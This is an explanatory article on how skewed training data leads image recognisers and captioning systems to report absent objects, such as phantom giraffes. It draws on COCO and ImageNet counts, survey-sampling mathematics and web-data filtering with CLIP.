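# How the Make-up of Training Data Distorts What AI Models Report, from Phantom Giraffes to Missing People

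## What does it mean for training data to be biased?

Training-data bias is a consistent difference between the examples an AI model learns from and the situations in which people later use it. People photograph, upload, label and describe some things far more often than others, so collections of pictures and text do not match the proportions of the world. A model that learns from such a collection makes mistakes in a consistent direction. In the late 2010s, for example, image recognisers reported giraffes in scenes that had none. Other cases are more serious, because some collections contain too few examples of a group of people.

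### How a model learns from pictures

A programmer can spell out how to sort a list of numbers, but there is no obvious way to do the same for recognising a cat, as Li, Johnson and Yeung (2017) explained in their Stanford lectures on image recognition. Researchers instead collect labelled pictures, train a model on them, and then test the model on new pictures. The labelled collection is the training set. Each label names a class, which is one of the categories the model can assign, such as "cat" or "giraffe".

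A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. The model uses those numbers in a long calculation, often with millions of adjustable values, to produce a score for each class. The values start out random, so the first scores are meaningless. The training program then goes through the labelled pictures again and again. When a picture of a cat gets a high score for "dog", the program adjusts the values slightly so that "cat" scores a little higher next time. After enough rounds, the scores are mostly right on the training set and, ideally, on pictures from elsewhere.

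Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write the goal of all this nudging as making the average of J(f(x), y) as small as possible, where x is a picture, y its label, f(x) the model's answer and J the penalty for a wrong answer. The average is taken only over the training set. Getting one kind of picture wrong therefore raises it a lot if that kind makes up half the collection, hardly at all if it turns up ten times in a million, and not at all if the collection leaves it out.

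Three types of model matter here. The first is the image classifier, and a Seoul National University course note defines its task as giving a picture one label from a fixed set of categories. A plain classifier picks a category even if none of them fits. The second is the captioning model, which learns from pictures that people have described and writes a sentence about a picture. The third is the vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together and either answers in text or scores how well the two match. Chat assistants that accept photographs are of this third type. A model that learns from sentences picks up both the skew in the pictures and people's habits about what is worth writing down.

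### From the world to the model's output

Four things are easily confused: the world, what people record of it, what a training set keeps of that record, and what the model reports. Even the example of a shoe shows how much they can differ.

Most people wear shoes, including work boots, sandals, heels and school shoes. The photographic record differs from what people wear. A portrait that stops at the waist leaves out the shoes, while a web shop that photographs a new sneaker from six angles adds six pictures of one shoe.

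A training set's labels can leave out objects that appear in its images. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs in which workers outlined individual objects. Its builders had "shoe" on their list of categories but collected no outlines for it because, according to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the photographs contained too many shoes. They left out hats and eyeglasses for the same reason, and blenders and hair brushes because there were too few.

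A model that learns its classes from those outlines cannot report a shoe, even when there are shoes in view. Google News Initiative's *bias in machine learning* gives an example of a different failure, in which a model learns "shoe" from pictures that are mostly of sneakers and then does not recognise high heels as shoes.

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) note in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that models absorb the skew in their training data and sometimes add to it, which researchers call bias amplification. A model can also affect later training data, because, as Suresh and Guttag point out, decisions made with it change the world from which people collect the next round of data.

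*Slot Based Image Augmentation System for Object Detection* (2019) reports that of the 118,287 images in COCO, 64,115 contain a person and 217 contain a toaster. A large difference in the number of examples per class is called class imbalance. The share of cases in which something is present is its base rate, so the base rate in these images is about 54 percent for people and about 0.2 percent for toasters.

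Class imbalance isn't always training-data bias, though. If toasters appear in two of every thousand training pictures and in two of every thousand pictures that users send in, the training data matches the model's use. The model may still recognize toasters poorly because it has had few examples to learn from. Suresh and Guttag make the same point about a group that forms 5 percent of a population, where a model can perform poorly on the group even if the sample is representative. Conversely, a dataset can be balanced and not match the world. *REVISE* (2020) describes how some dataset builders mirror the world's uneven counts, while others, including ImageNet's, deliberately depart from them by aiming for roughly equal numbers per class.

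Whether a dataset has too many or too few examples of an object depends on what the object is compared with. *REVISE* gives an example from COCO, where ovens and refrigerators each appear less often than the median object class but about twice as often as the average appliance.

### Why more of the same data does not help

Every finite collection of data differs from the truth by some amount, and the data is biased when those errors don't cancel out. The JCGM, the committee responsible for the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of an error that stays constant or varies predictably when a measurement is repeated. Random error varies unpredictably, and its expected average is generally zero. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), written for the US standards agency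 NIST, makes the same distinction, saying that random error may distort one result but "balances out on the average", while bias does not.

Suppose that 30 percent of the shoes people wear are sneakers, but sneakers make up 60 percent of the shoes in web-shop photographs. In a random sample of 100 shop photographs, between 50 and 70 percent will show sneakers 19 times out of 20. With 10,000 photographs the range narrows to between 59 and 61 percent, and with a million to between 59.9 and 60.1. The random error is then almost gone, but the estimate is still 30 points too high because the extra photographs came from the same shops. A random sample of 100 shoes that people are wearing would give a less precise but much more accurate estimate, usually between 21 and 39 percent.

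This has happened in surveys of US vaccine uptake, with money and policy at stake. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. One survey recruited through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been, and by mid-May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited much more carefully, was 4.2 points off. The Facebook survey was wrong partly because its sample had too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to have been vaccinated.

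Their explanation rests on an exact formula:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who responded, and σ measures how much people's answers differ. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether someone responds and what their answer is. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. If vaccinated people are slightly more willing to fill in surveys, ρ is no longer close to zero, and the square root multiplies it by a large number when the sample is a small part of the population.

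Goldman and Tsotsos apply the same reasoning to collections of pictures. Suppose a collection holds half of all the pictures a model could be shown, and the correlation between a picture's being in the collection and the model's getting it right is 0.1. The square root is then 1 and σ is at most 0.5, so the measured accuracy is off by at most 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points. A random sample of 100 pictures would be about as accurate. Real collections hold far less than half. If a collection holds one picture in a hundred, a correlation of 0.01 is enough to produce the same error.

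A skewed sample can be bad for one question and decent for another. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of one of the criticised surveys, argues that for deciding where to send resources, the survey's effective sample was still thousands of responses a week or more. The record on comparing places is mixed. Bradley and colleagues ranked the US states by vaccine uptake, using first the Facebook survey and then the official counts. The two rankings agreed weakly in March 2021 (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but fairly well in May (0.78).

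The other reason is that Goldman and Tsotsos are writing about the pictures used to test models, and training a model differs from estimating a percentage. Collecting more pictures from the web shops brings in more heels along with the sneakers, and a model may need only so many heels to learn what one looks like. More data from a skewed source can therefore make a model better at recognising things, even though the proportions in the data stay just as wrong.

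Adding the kind of data that is missing helps only if missing data was the problem. Suresh and Guttag give an invented example. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men, so she adds pictures of women until the numbers are equal, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same fix on a model that underrates female job candidates, but it doesn't help. His labels are human assessors' ratings, used as a stand-in for ability, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

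### Two meanings of "bias"

In everyday speech a biased system is one that treats some group unfairly. In statistics the word carries no blame. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, split the idea of "biased data" accordingly. Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. Societal bias is present when the data record the world accurately and the world they record is unjust. (Strictly, they add, statisticians apply the word to methods of estimation and not to data at all.)

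Statistical bias and unfairness often occur together. The smile detector's training set had too few women, a statistical fault, and the detector worked worse for women, which is unfair. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of arrest records used to measure crime. Where police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, that injustice makes the records overstate the group's share of crime.

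Even if someone could measure crime perfectly, Mitchell and colleagues argue, the data would be free of statistical bias but not moral bias, since crime rates, and even the definition of crime, reflect social conditions. Image search raises the same issue in a milder form. Suresh and Guttag mention that women led 5 percent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and ask whether a search for "CEO" should return 5 percent women. A training set with that proportion would be accurate, but counting can't settle whether it would be acceptable, and people who disagree about which inequalities are legitimate will disagree about that too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) says that whether a dataset contains such "historical bias" depends on a prior assumption about which differences between groups ought to exist.

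The separation also runs the other way. A phantom giraffe is a clear case of statistical bias, and it wrongs nobody.

Official definitions of bias do little to clarify the term. One from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), quoted by Schwartz and colleagues, defines bias by how far a reference value "deviates from the truth". Another ISO document, quoted in *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024), defines it as a systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups. Neither definition mentions injustice. The clearest usage is probably that of *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), which uses "bias" as a neutral description and "fairness" for the moral question. On that usage, some biases do harm, some make no moral difference, and engineers introduce some deliberately to cancel out others.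 "Training-data bias" is neutral in the same way, because it means a gap between the data and their use, whether or not anyone is harmed.

### The main kinds of skew

Researchers have catalogued dozens of ways for a collection to go wrong. Five come up constantly with pictures and captions:

- Selection: the collector prefers certain kinds of picture, such as street scenes, and the model's users don't.
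- Convenience: the collector takes whatever is easiest to get, such as the top results of an image search.
- Missing negatives: the collection has too few pictures without the thing in question, such as open sea with no boat on it.
- Reporting: people mention or record things at rates that differ from how often those things exist or happen.
- Labelling: different workers give the same kind of object different labels, or one label covers things that look nothing alike.

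The entries on selection and labelling follow *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022), and those on convenience and missing negatives follow Goldman and Tsotsos. For reporting, Google's *A new course to teach people about fairness in machine learning* gives the example of people describing a photograph of bananas, who may not mention that the bananas are yellow unless the colour seems odd to them.

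In practice, these kinds of bias occur together. Someone who wants pictures of boats types "boat" into a search engine because it is convenient. The results are all boats, nearly all on water, and nobody thinks to search for "no boat". In such a collection, water is almost as good a sign of a boat as a hull is. Goldman and Tsotsos's example of a model that no one should trust is one that detects ships by the water around them.

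## Why did image recognisers report giraffes that were not there?

The usual explanation, which may well be right, is that the training sets contained too many pictures of giraffes. But much of the story comes from Janelle Shane, an optics researcher who writes about AI's odd mistakes, and in 2018 she called this explanation a rumour. She later gave a different, better-supported explanation for one of the systems, Visual Chatbot.

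### The reports

Complaints about giraffes go back at least to April 2016, when Engadget (2016) tried CaptionBot, a Microsoft tool that wrote a sentence about any photograph a user uploaded. Engadget found some captions accurate and others "hilariously wrong". The Daily Dot joked about the same tool that "when in doubt, the AI just assumes everything is giraffes", and gave a user's Twitter post as its example.

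CaptionBot was made for fun, but according to Microsoft, the research project behind it also led to the captioning service in Cognitive Services, a set of tools that developers could build into their own programs. The same technology supported Word, PowerPoint and Seeing AI, an app for blind people. People who rely on a caption because they can't see the picture have no easy way to notice when it mentions a giraffe that isn't there.

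Microsoft's *Computer Vision API (v3.0)*, which documents a later version of the service, suggests how a giraffe could get into a description. The service bases its descriptions on content tags, which are words for what the picture seems to contain, so a wrong "giraffe" tag can produce a sentence about a giraffe. The service ranks its descriptions by confidence, but even the top one may have a low score. An app that doesn't check the score may therefore present a weak guess as fact.

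Shane tested Microsoft's service in March 2018 for her blog, AI Weirdness. By then she was calling it the computer vision API of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Her post was about the sheep that the service reported in empty meadows. She mentioned giraffes only in passing, when she described how image recognisers took goats in trees for birds or possibly giraffes. She wrote that Azure was "somewhat notorious" for reporting giraffes everywhere because of "a rumored overabundance of giraffes in the original dataset". She didn't say which dataset she meant or where she had heard the rumour.

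A few days later the magazine Nautilus reprinted the post as *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), so the same remark there isn't independent evidence. The post also mentions a Twitter thread with many more strange captions, but these are weak evidence about Azure because Shane made most of them with a different captioning model, NeuralTalk2.

The joke spread anyway, and in an October 2020 interview, Penumbric's *Data, Bias, and ... Giraffes*, Shane called giraffes "a bit of a running joke" in machine learning. In *AI vs a giraffe with no spots* (2023), a post about a giraffe born without the usual markings, she wrote that early algorithms had been especially prone to reporting giraffes where there were none, but neither the post nor the interview gives a count of these errors.

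Visual Chatbot, built by a group of academic researchers, wrote a caption for a picture and then answered questions about it. In June 2018, Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that it reported animals in pictures that had none, such as pictures of bare rocks. It captioned a picture of a plain stick lying on dirt "a bird is standing on a rock in the snow". The post doesn't mention giraffes, but Shane discussed them in an October 2023 talk, which the finance firm G-Research published as *The Distinguished Speaker Series with Janelle Shane (Talk and Q&A)* (2023). She said that when someone asked Visual Chatbot how many giraffes were in a picture, it almost always reported at least one.

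### Too many pictures of giraffes

A training set could easily end up with too many giraffes, because a giraffe is such a rare and exciting sight that anyone who sees one is almost certain to take a photo. Shane gives this explanation in her 2019 book *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You*, according to a review in Chemistry World.

A little evidence comes from someone who wrote questions for VQA, a dataset of more than 250,000 images with questions and answers about them. In a comment included in NYU lecture slides credited to the computer vision researcher Devi Parikh, the writer joked about giving up state secrets if threatened with more pictures of skateboards, trains, Indian food and giraffes, and begged for "no more giraffes". One worker's complaint is much weaker evidence than a count, especially since a giraffe is easier to remember than a car. The comment is also about VQA, whereas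 Shane's rumour was about Azure. The rumour could have been about COCO, a photo collection that has Microsoft's name in its title and whose giraffes anyone can count, but Shane didn't say so.

A large surplus of giraffes in the training data wouldn't be enough to cause the mistake. Shane pointed out in her 2023 talk that a model trained to detect a rare event can score well by predicting that it never happens, and giraffes appear in only a small minority of pictures even in a collection with far too many of them. More than half of COCO's images contain a person, so a model that always gave the most common answer would report people, not giraffes. For a model to answer "giraffe", the picture has to resemble the training pictures of giraffes in some way, perhaps because it shows trees, dry grass or a blotchy pattern. The mistake therefore depends on how often giraffes appear in training pictures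 similar to the new one.

Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of trees in dappled light, and 60 of them contain a giraffe. A model that can't make out the animal itself is right most often on these pictures if it reports a giraffe every time. If users then upload 100 similar pictures and only one contains a giraffe, the model will report 99 giraffes that are not there.

There are two ways to fix this. Removing half the giraffe pictures leaves 30 giraffes in 70 pictures, or 43 percent. Adding 60 pictures of trees with no animal gives 60 giraffes in 160 pictures, or 37.5 percent. Either way, "no giraffe" becomes the better guess. So for any one kind of scene, "too many giraffes" and "too few empty scenes" can describe the same imbalance, and either could explain a phantom giraffe among trees.

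The explanations make different predictions about the model's other mistakes. If the cause is too many giraffes in the training data, the model should report phantom giraffes more often than phantom zebras or elephants, and retraining it with fewer giraffe pictures should remove the phantom giraffes but not the other phantom animals. The mistakes should also be most common in unclear pictures, which provide the least evidence against a giraffe. Shane's description in Penumbric fits that last prediction, since she said "giraffe" tended to come out when the algorithm "really didn't know". But her remark is a general impression, and she doesn't compare giraffes with other animals.

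### Too few pictures of nothing in particular

Shane thought Visual Chatbot reported animals on the rocks because most of its training pictures had something in them, such as a bird or a person. It might never have processed a picture of just rocks during training. If this is right, models should report phantom animals of every kind, and the surroundings should influence which kind. A model might report a bird on a rock, a sheep in a meadow and a giraffe under a tree.

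*Visual Dialog* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind Visual Chatbot, gives some support to the idea that the training data had too few empty pictures. It used pictures from COCO because their everyday scenes contain several objects each, which gives people plenty to talk about. A photograph of bare rocks would have been a poor choice. The bird on the stick is also hard to explain by an excess of giraffe pictures. But a shortage of empty pictures doesn't explain why people singled out giraffes when they complained about Microsoft's captions, so Azure may have been trained on too many giraffes as well as too few empty pictures.

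Visual Chatbot's design probably made its mistakes harder to undo. Each conversation in the training data began with a caption that a person had written for the picture, so models trained on it had little opportunity to learn that a caption might be badly wrong. Photographs from the public had no such caption, so the system wrote its own. Its answers were consistent as a result. Shane noticed that once the system had identified something as an apple, it went on to describe the thing as red and medium-sized, as apples usually are.

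*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that more recent models, when given no image at all, still described details such as car license plates and brain nodules. In medical cases, their answers leaned towards disease. A shortage of empty pictures in training might contribute to this, but there are other possible causes, such as training that rewards a full answer over an admission that the picture is missing.

### Questions only about things that are there

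Shane gave her clearest explanation of Visual Chatbot's giraffes in an interview with Business101 shortly before her book came out in November 2019. The AI had learned from questions that people asked and answered about photos, and nobody asked "How many giraffes are there?" when the answer was zero. The AI therefore always gave a number above zero, even for a photo with no giraffes.

If she is right, the giraffe comes from the user's question. Asking how many zebras or umbrellas are in the picture should produce phantom zebras or umbrellas just as easily, and a training set with the right number of giraffe pictures wouldn't help. But this can't explain the errors from CaptionBot or Azure's captions and tags, because users gave those systems a photograph without asking about giraffes.

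The training data seems at first to contradict her. Das and colleagues wanted to reduce visual priming bias, the tendency of people who can see a picture to ask only about things that are in it. They paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. One worker saw only a caption and asked ten questions to help imagine the scene, while the other saw the picture and answered. The paper analyses a version of the dataset with 1,232,870 question-and-answer pairs on about 123,000 pictures.

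The method reduced the share of yes-or-no questions answered "yes". It was 61.4 percent in VQA, whose question writers could see the pictures, and 46.96 percent in the new dataset. Training on the new dataset therefore gave a model many examples in which the thing asked about wasn't there.

"How many giraffes are there?" is a counting question, and people rarely ask it without a reason. Das and colleagues found that questioners generally began with whatever the caption mentioned. For example, a caption about an elephant walking away from a pool was followed by the question "Is there only 1 elephant?" A worker might well ask how many giraffes there are if the caption mentions one, but almost certainly won't if it describes a kitchen. Hiding the picture from questioners therefore does little to produce counting questions about giraffes with the answer "zero". The "no" answers probably came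 more from exploratory yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were people in the scene.

So Shane's explanation still holds, but more narrowly than she stated it, for questions that assume a giraffe is present. If it is right, "Are there any giraffes?" should get a correct "no" more often than "How many giraffes are there?" gets a correct "zero". She doesn't report comparing the two, but she did find that small changes in wording could reverse an answer. Visual Chatbot answered "no" to "do bunnies fly?" and "yes" to "can bunnies fly?", and questions about whether one thing had another almost always got a "yes", including one about bunnies and spaceships.

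Another part of Shane's account fits the data less well. In the 2023 talk she said that the people in the training data always knew what was going on and answered confidently, which accidentally taught the system to bluff. But Das and colleagues report that some answers were "I can't tell" or "I can't see", because the questioners sometimes asked about things that no one could tell from the picture. Shane's own 2018 post describes the system expressing doubt in a similar way, without having learned when the excuse was true. If it couldn't give the colour of something, it would reply that the photo was black and white, even when the photo was in colour.

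*MIRAGE* suggests a check that would suit Visual Chatbot well, which is to take the picture away and see whether the answers change. If they hardly change, the model isn't basing them on the picture. A researcher could ask the system how many giraffes there are in each of a hundred different photographs and then in a blank image. If the answer were "one" nearly every time, the wording of the question would probably be the cause.

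### How often did it happen?

Shane's posts and interviews give no rate of false giraffe reports for Azure or Visual Chatbot. Anecdotes can't supply one, because people are more likely to share a caption that puts a giraffe in a kitchen than one that correctly describes a street. Geoff Boeing used a bot called CityDescriber to run Microsoft's captioning algorithm on city photographs, and wrote that the algorithm described most of them in a "literal, accurate, and mundane way". City streets are an easier test than goats in trees, but his experience helps balance a collection of the funniest failures.

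A fairly low error rate would have been enough to start the joke. If a captioning service reported a giraffe in one of every 10,000 pictures that had none, a million such pictures would produce about 100 phantom giraffes, but most users would never see one.

To measure the rate, someone can run the service on photographs that contain no giraffes and count the giraffes it reports, but the sample has to be large. If 300 randomly chosen photographs produced no phantom giraffes, the true rate would probably be below 1 percent (with 95 percent confidence), but it could still be one in 10,000. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 30,000 photographs with no mistakes.

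Even then, the rate alone wouldn't show that too many giraffe pictures caused the false reports. A better test would count false reports for many animals and compare them with the number of training pictures of each. If the rumour about Azure was right, animals that were more common in the training pictures than in users' photographs should generally produce more false reports, and giraffes should be near the top. That comparison needs the training set of the version people were complaining about. The data behind a related research system might not be good enough, because a company can retrain a commercial service on different pictures without changing its name.

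## How do culture and convenience decide what enters a training set?

The people who build a training set first decide which things to name, and their idea of an ordinary object depends partly on their culture. They then collect pictures, usually from wherever they are easy to get. Both choices are unusually clear in Microsoft COCO, the 2014 collection of everyday photographs, because its builders described their method and published their labels. Anyone can count how many of the photographs are labelled as containing a giraffe.

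### Choosing the classes

COCO's builders wanted objects that a four-year-old would easily recognise. According to *Microsoft COCO*, they started with the classes of PASCAL VOC, an earlier image dataset, and added names of visible objects from a list of very common words. They also asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name every object they saw, indoors and outdoors, and ended up with 272 candidates.

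The appendix describes the exercise with the children a little differently, as "free recall", which normally means naming things from memory. The difference matters for giraffes because a child looking around a kitchen or a street won't see one, but a child thinking of animals may well name one, since picture books are full of them. The candidates include an aardvark, a dinosaur and a jetpack, so some of them probably came from memory or from toys. The paper doesn't state where the giraffe came from.

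The authors then scored each candidate from 1 to 5, based on how common it was, how useful it would be in practice and how much it differed from the other candidates. Bicycle and dog ranked highest. Elephant made the top 20, a few places below cow. Giraffe ranked roughly 100th, about 50 places below chicken and also behind duck, squirrel and fish. Yet the final 91 classes include giraffe and none of those four animals.

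Besides holding the vote, the builders tried to balance the number of classes across groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture. They dropped classes for which they would struggle to find 5,000 instances. An instance is one individual object, so a photograph of three giraffes contains three. They also kept all 20 PASCAL VOC classes so that researchers could compare new results with old ones, which guaranteed a place for six animals: bird, cat, cow, dog, horse and sheep. COCO added bear, elephant, giraffe and zebra, which most people see in zoos, if at all.

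"Microsoft COCO: Common Objects in Context" doesn't say which rule removed the chicken, the duck or the squirrel. "Bird" already covered the first two, and separate classes for them would have forced workers to decide whether a duck was a "duck" or a "bird". That doesn't explain the squirrel's removal. It may have failed the 5,000 test, or the animal group may have been full. The 5,000 rule was fairly loose, since only 82 of the 91 classes passed that mark. Toasters, with so few pictures, were almost certainly among the nine that didn't.

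These were reasonable decisions for a research dataset. The classes were meant to be diverse and hard for a computer, and a giraffe looks less like a dog than a squirrel does. But the decisions cause problems when someone trains a model on those classes and then runs it on whatever people happen to photograph.

Like the shoes, any squirrels in the pictures went without outlines. Workers marked a class by dragging its icon from a panel onto the picture, and the panel had no icon for a squirrel. For the classes on the list, the labels are thorough. Eight workers looked at each picture, and the authors estimate that together they found over 99 percent of the listed classes that were present. (COCO also has five written captions per picture, and those could mention a squirrel.)

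### Finding the pictures

The photographs came from Flickr, a site where amateur photographers upload pictures with keywords. A search for "dog" tended to return one large dog in the middle of the frame. The builders wanted messier scenes, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which often returned pictures with several other objects as well. They also paired objects with 40 kinds of place, including kitchens, beaches, farms and parking lots, but not zoos or savannas.

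When an object rarely appeared alongside others, the builders searched for it alone and had workers throw out the pictures that looked too posed. The paper doesn't name these objects, though giraffes are a plausible example. The builders also took at most five pictures that one photographer had taken within a short time, which kept a single safari album from supplying a hundred nearly identical giraffe pictures.

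Because almost every search for COCO's pictures began with the name of an object, very few of the pictures lack one. Dataset Ninja, a catalogue of image datasets, counts 41,739 pictures without annotations in the 2017 edition. Most of these are the 40,670 test pictures, whose labels the builders withheld. In the other 1,069, or 0.9 percent of the 123,287 training and validation pictures, nobody marked any of the 80 classes in the released data. Some of these may still contain objects outside those classes.

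This count is relevant to Janelle Shane's guess that Visual Chatbot might never have processed a picture of just rocks. According to Voxel51's *COCO-2017*, the 2014 and 2017 editions use the same images and only divide them differently, so the roughly 123,000 COCO pictures used in Visual Chatbot's training data are probably the ones counted here. A few could still show bare rocks, but her guess was close.

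### How many giraffes are there?

COCO's published annotations for the 2017 training split, the part of the collection meant for training, give these counts for four of its animals:

| Class | Training images containing it | Share of all 118,287 images |
|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 2,546 | 2.2% |
| Elephant | 2,143 | 1.8% |
| Cow | 1,968 | 1.7% |
| Zebra | 1,916 | 1.6% |

So more pictures contain giraffes than cows, even though cattle far outnumber giraffes in the world. The estimates for the four giraffe species in the Giraffe Conservation Foundation's *State of Giraffe 2025* (2025) add up to about 140,700 animals in the wild. Leatherbiz's *EU reports fall in cattle herd as global figures grow* (2026) cites a UN Food and Agriculture Organization figure of nearly 1.6 billion cattle for 2024.

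COCO therefore has one giraffe picture for every 55 living giraffes and one cow picture for every 800,000 or so cattle. Relative to cattle, giraffes are over-represented by a factor of nearly 15,000. If COCO matched the real proportions of the two animals, it would have less than one giraffe picture to go with its 1,968 cow pictures.

The exact factor is approximate. The cattle total is an estimate, with no official figure for India. Our World in Data's *Number of cattle* (2026) explains that the total includes yaks and leaves out buffalo, and COCO's workers may have used a different definition. None of this could explain a difference of four orders of magnitude.

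A bigger problem is that a census of animals is the wrong comparison for most purposes, because people don't choose which mammals to photograph at random. Visitors may photograph one zoo giraffe hundreds of times a day while a herd of cattle goes unphotographed for months. For a captioning service, the relevant figure is the share of its users' pictures that contain a giraffe. In COCO, one picture in 46 does, a share that probably few groups of users would match, other than a safari company's.

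Giraffes rank around the middle of COCO's 80 classes, and benches, the tenth most common class in Dataset Ninja's table, appear in more than twice as many pictures. Giraffes are overrepresented only compared with the real world. So are elephants and zebras, which counts against the theory that too many giraffe pictures caused the phantom giraffes. If false reports rose in proportion to the number of training pictures, a model trained on COCO would report about 19 percent more phantom giraffes than phantom elephants, and 33 percent more than phantom zebras. Those differences seem too small to explain why giraffes in particular became famous. Perhaps the systems people complained about learned from other data, or trees and dry grass look more like giraffe pictures than elephant pictures, or people remembered the phantom giraffes better than the other phantom animals.

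The counts also complicate Shane's explanation that giraffes get into datasets because everyone who sees one takes a photo. COCO has thousands of giraffes because its builders chose giraffe as a class and searched Flickr for them. Eager photographers made it possible to find that many, but the builders would probably have collected a lot of squirrels if they had chosen squirrel as a class instead.

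Once an image collection exists, using its pictures is easier than preparing new ones. In 2020, Shane wrote on AI Weirdness about researchers who had trained a model to turn giraffes into birds. They used 2,546 giraffe pictures with the animals already outlined, the same number as in COCO's training split, so the pictures very likely came from there. Labelling COCO took more than 70,000 hours. A researcher who needs outlined animals can download its giraffes for free but would have to pay someone to outline squirrels.

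### ImageNet's animals

ImageNet, a larger and older collection than COCO, shows a similar pattern. It was released in 2009, and its most widely used version sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) found in *Bugs in the Data* that 269 of those classes are wild animals. Another 127 are domestic breeds.

The choice of wild animals follows human interest much more closely than it follows the number of species in nature. There are 93 classes of mammals and 27 of insects, although scientists know of about 6,000 mammal species and a million insect species. That is one class for every 65 mammal species and one for every 37,000 insect species. The choice does not follow what people see most often either, since anyone with a garden sees more insects than mammals.

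What gets included also depends on who is interested. Of the world's roughly sixty eagle species, only the bald eagle, the national bird of the United States, has its own class. Of the 25 bird classes that refer to a single species, 60 percent are of birds found in the United States, where only 8.4 percent of the world's bird species occur. Classes with broader names also favour American species. For example, 62 percent of the pictures labelled "jay" show the blue jay.

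ImageNet's builders found candidate pictures through web searches and had members of the public check them. Luccioni and Rolnick asked 20 experts to review the 13,450 pictures of wild animals in the validation set, 50 for each class. The experts judged that 12.3 percent were mislabelled. The rate was 7 percent for birds and 27 percent for reptiles, and in five classes more than 90 percent of the pictures had the wrong label.

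The worst class was the black-footed ferret, an endangered, nocturnal animal that people rarely see. Only 2 of its 50 pictures were correct, and almost all the others showed pet ferrets indoors. Convenience led to these errors, because the builders needed pictures of ferrets, the web had plenty, and the people checking them couldn't tell the species apart. COCO's giraffes show the opposite effect, because giraffes are rare in the world but easy to find on Flickr and almost impossible to confuse with anything else.

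Expert labelling would correct the ferret labels, but it wouldn't change where and when people take pictures. Thorp's *Birds Through A Knowing Glass* describes eBird, a platform to which birdwatchers submit sightings, photographs and recordings. More than 2,000 experienced volunteers review the unusual reports, and the results help train Merlin, an app that identifies birds. The labels are good, but in the United States, fewer than half as many birdwatchers filed checklists on the first Monday of October as on the first Monday of May. The Swainson's thrush, a shy brown bird, is mostly silent in autumn, so it is hard to record at a time when fewer birdwatchers are out.

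### Taking labels from web pages

Luccioni points out in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that ImageNet's method of collecting pictures from the web and paying people to check them became the standard way to make a dataset. This method doesn't scale to billions of pictures. LAION-5B, a collection from the German-founded non-profit LAION, has 5.86 billion pictures with accompanying text. At one second per picture, one person would need about 186 years without sleep to check them all.

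LAION's researchers started with web pages rather than a list of classes. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) describes how they went through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted links to pictures along with their alt-text. Alt-text is a description that a web page stores with a picture, mainly for people who can't see it.

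Collecting images from the web removes one source of skew, because no committee votes on which categories to include. But it leaves the choice to the people who run websites. They add pictures for their own reasons, often to sell something, and describe some carefully and others not at all. A shop has a reason to describe a sneaker, but hardly anyone has a reason to post a picture of bare rocks with the text "bare rocks, no animals". The shortage of empty scenes in COCO may well persist in web data, although this is a guess based on how the data is gathered, not a count.

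Companies have become reluctant to disclose their training data, so it is harder to say how they choose it for current models. Taylor and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose earliest versions were trained on LAION's pictures. For a 2024 version, its maker mentioned only "a wide variety of data", including synthetic and filtered public data. The studies that follow therefore mostly cover public datasets and filters, which companies may or may not still use.

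### Filtering by how well picture and text match

Alt-text is often wrong or useless, so dataset builders filter out bad image-text pairs with a vision-language model, usually CLIP. CLIP turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers, and the closer the lists are, the higher the pair's CLIP score. The builders keep the pairs that score above some threshold.

Filtering works well by the usual measure, the accuracy of models trained on the selected data. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) reports a test on DataComp, a benchmark in which each filter selects from the same pool of image-text pairs. Researchers then train a new CLIP model on each selection and test it on 38 tasks. The paper's own filters each kept a quarter of the pool, and models trained on those selections were 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate at ImageNet classification than a model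 trained on the whole pool. None of the new filters beat plain CLIP score.

Averaged over all the tasks, though, the models trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the model trained on everything. That saving in data is useful, but the gain on ImageNet didn't carry over to the tasks as a whole. ImageNet is also a poor measure of what was filtered out. For example, it has so few insect classes that a filter could remove most of the beetle images and hardly lower the score.

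CLIP filtering may discard varied pictures of a class more often than typical ones. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) compared high-scoring pictures with a group of typical examples and a group of more varied ones. By three measures of similarity, the high scorers were closer to the typical group. The paper suggests that training on this selection makes models worse, including on new kinds of picture. It used computer-generated images and ten simple classes, so the result may not transfer to web photographs. If it does, a clean side view of a sneaker will pass the filter more often than an old sandal half hidden under a bed.

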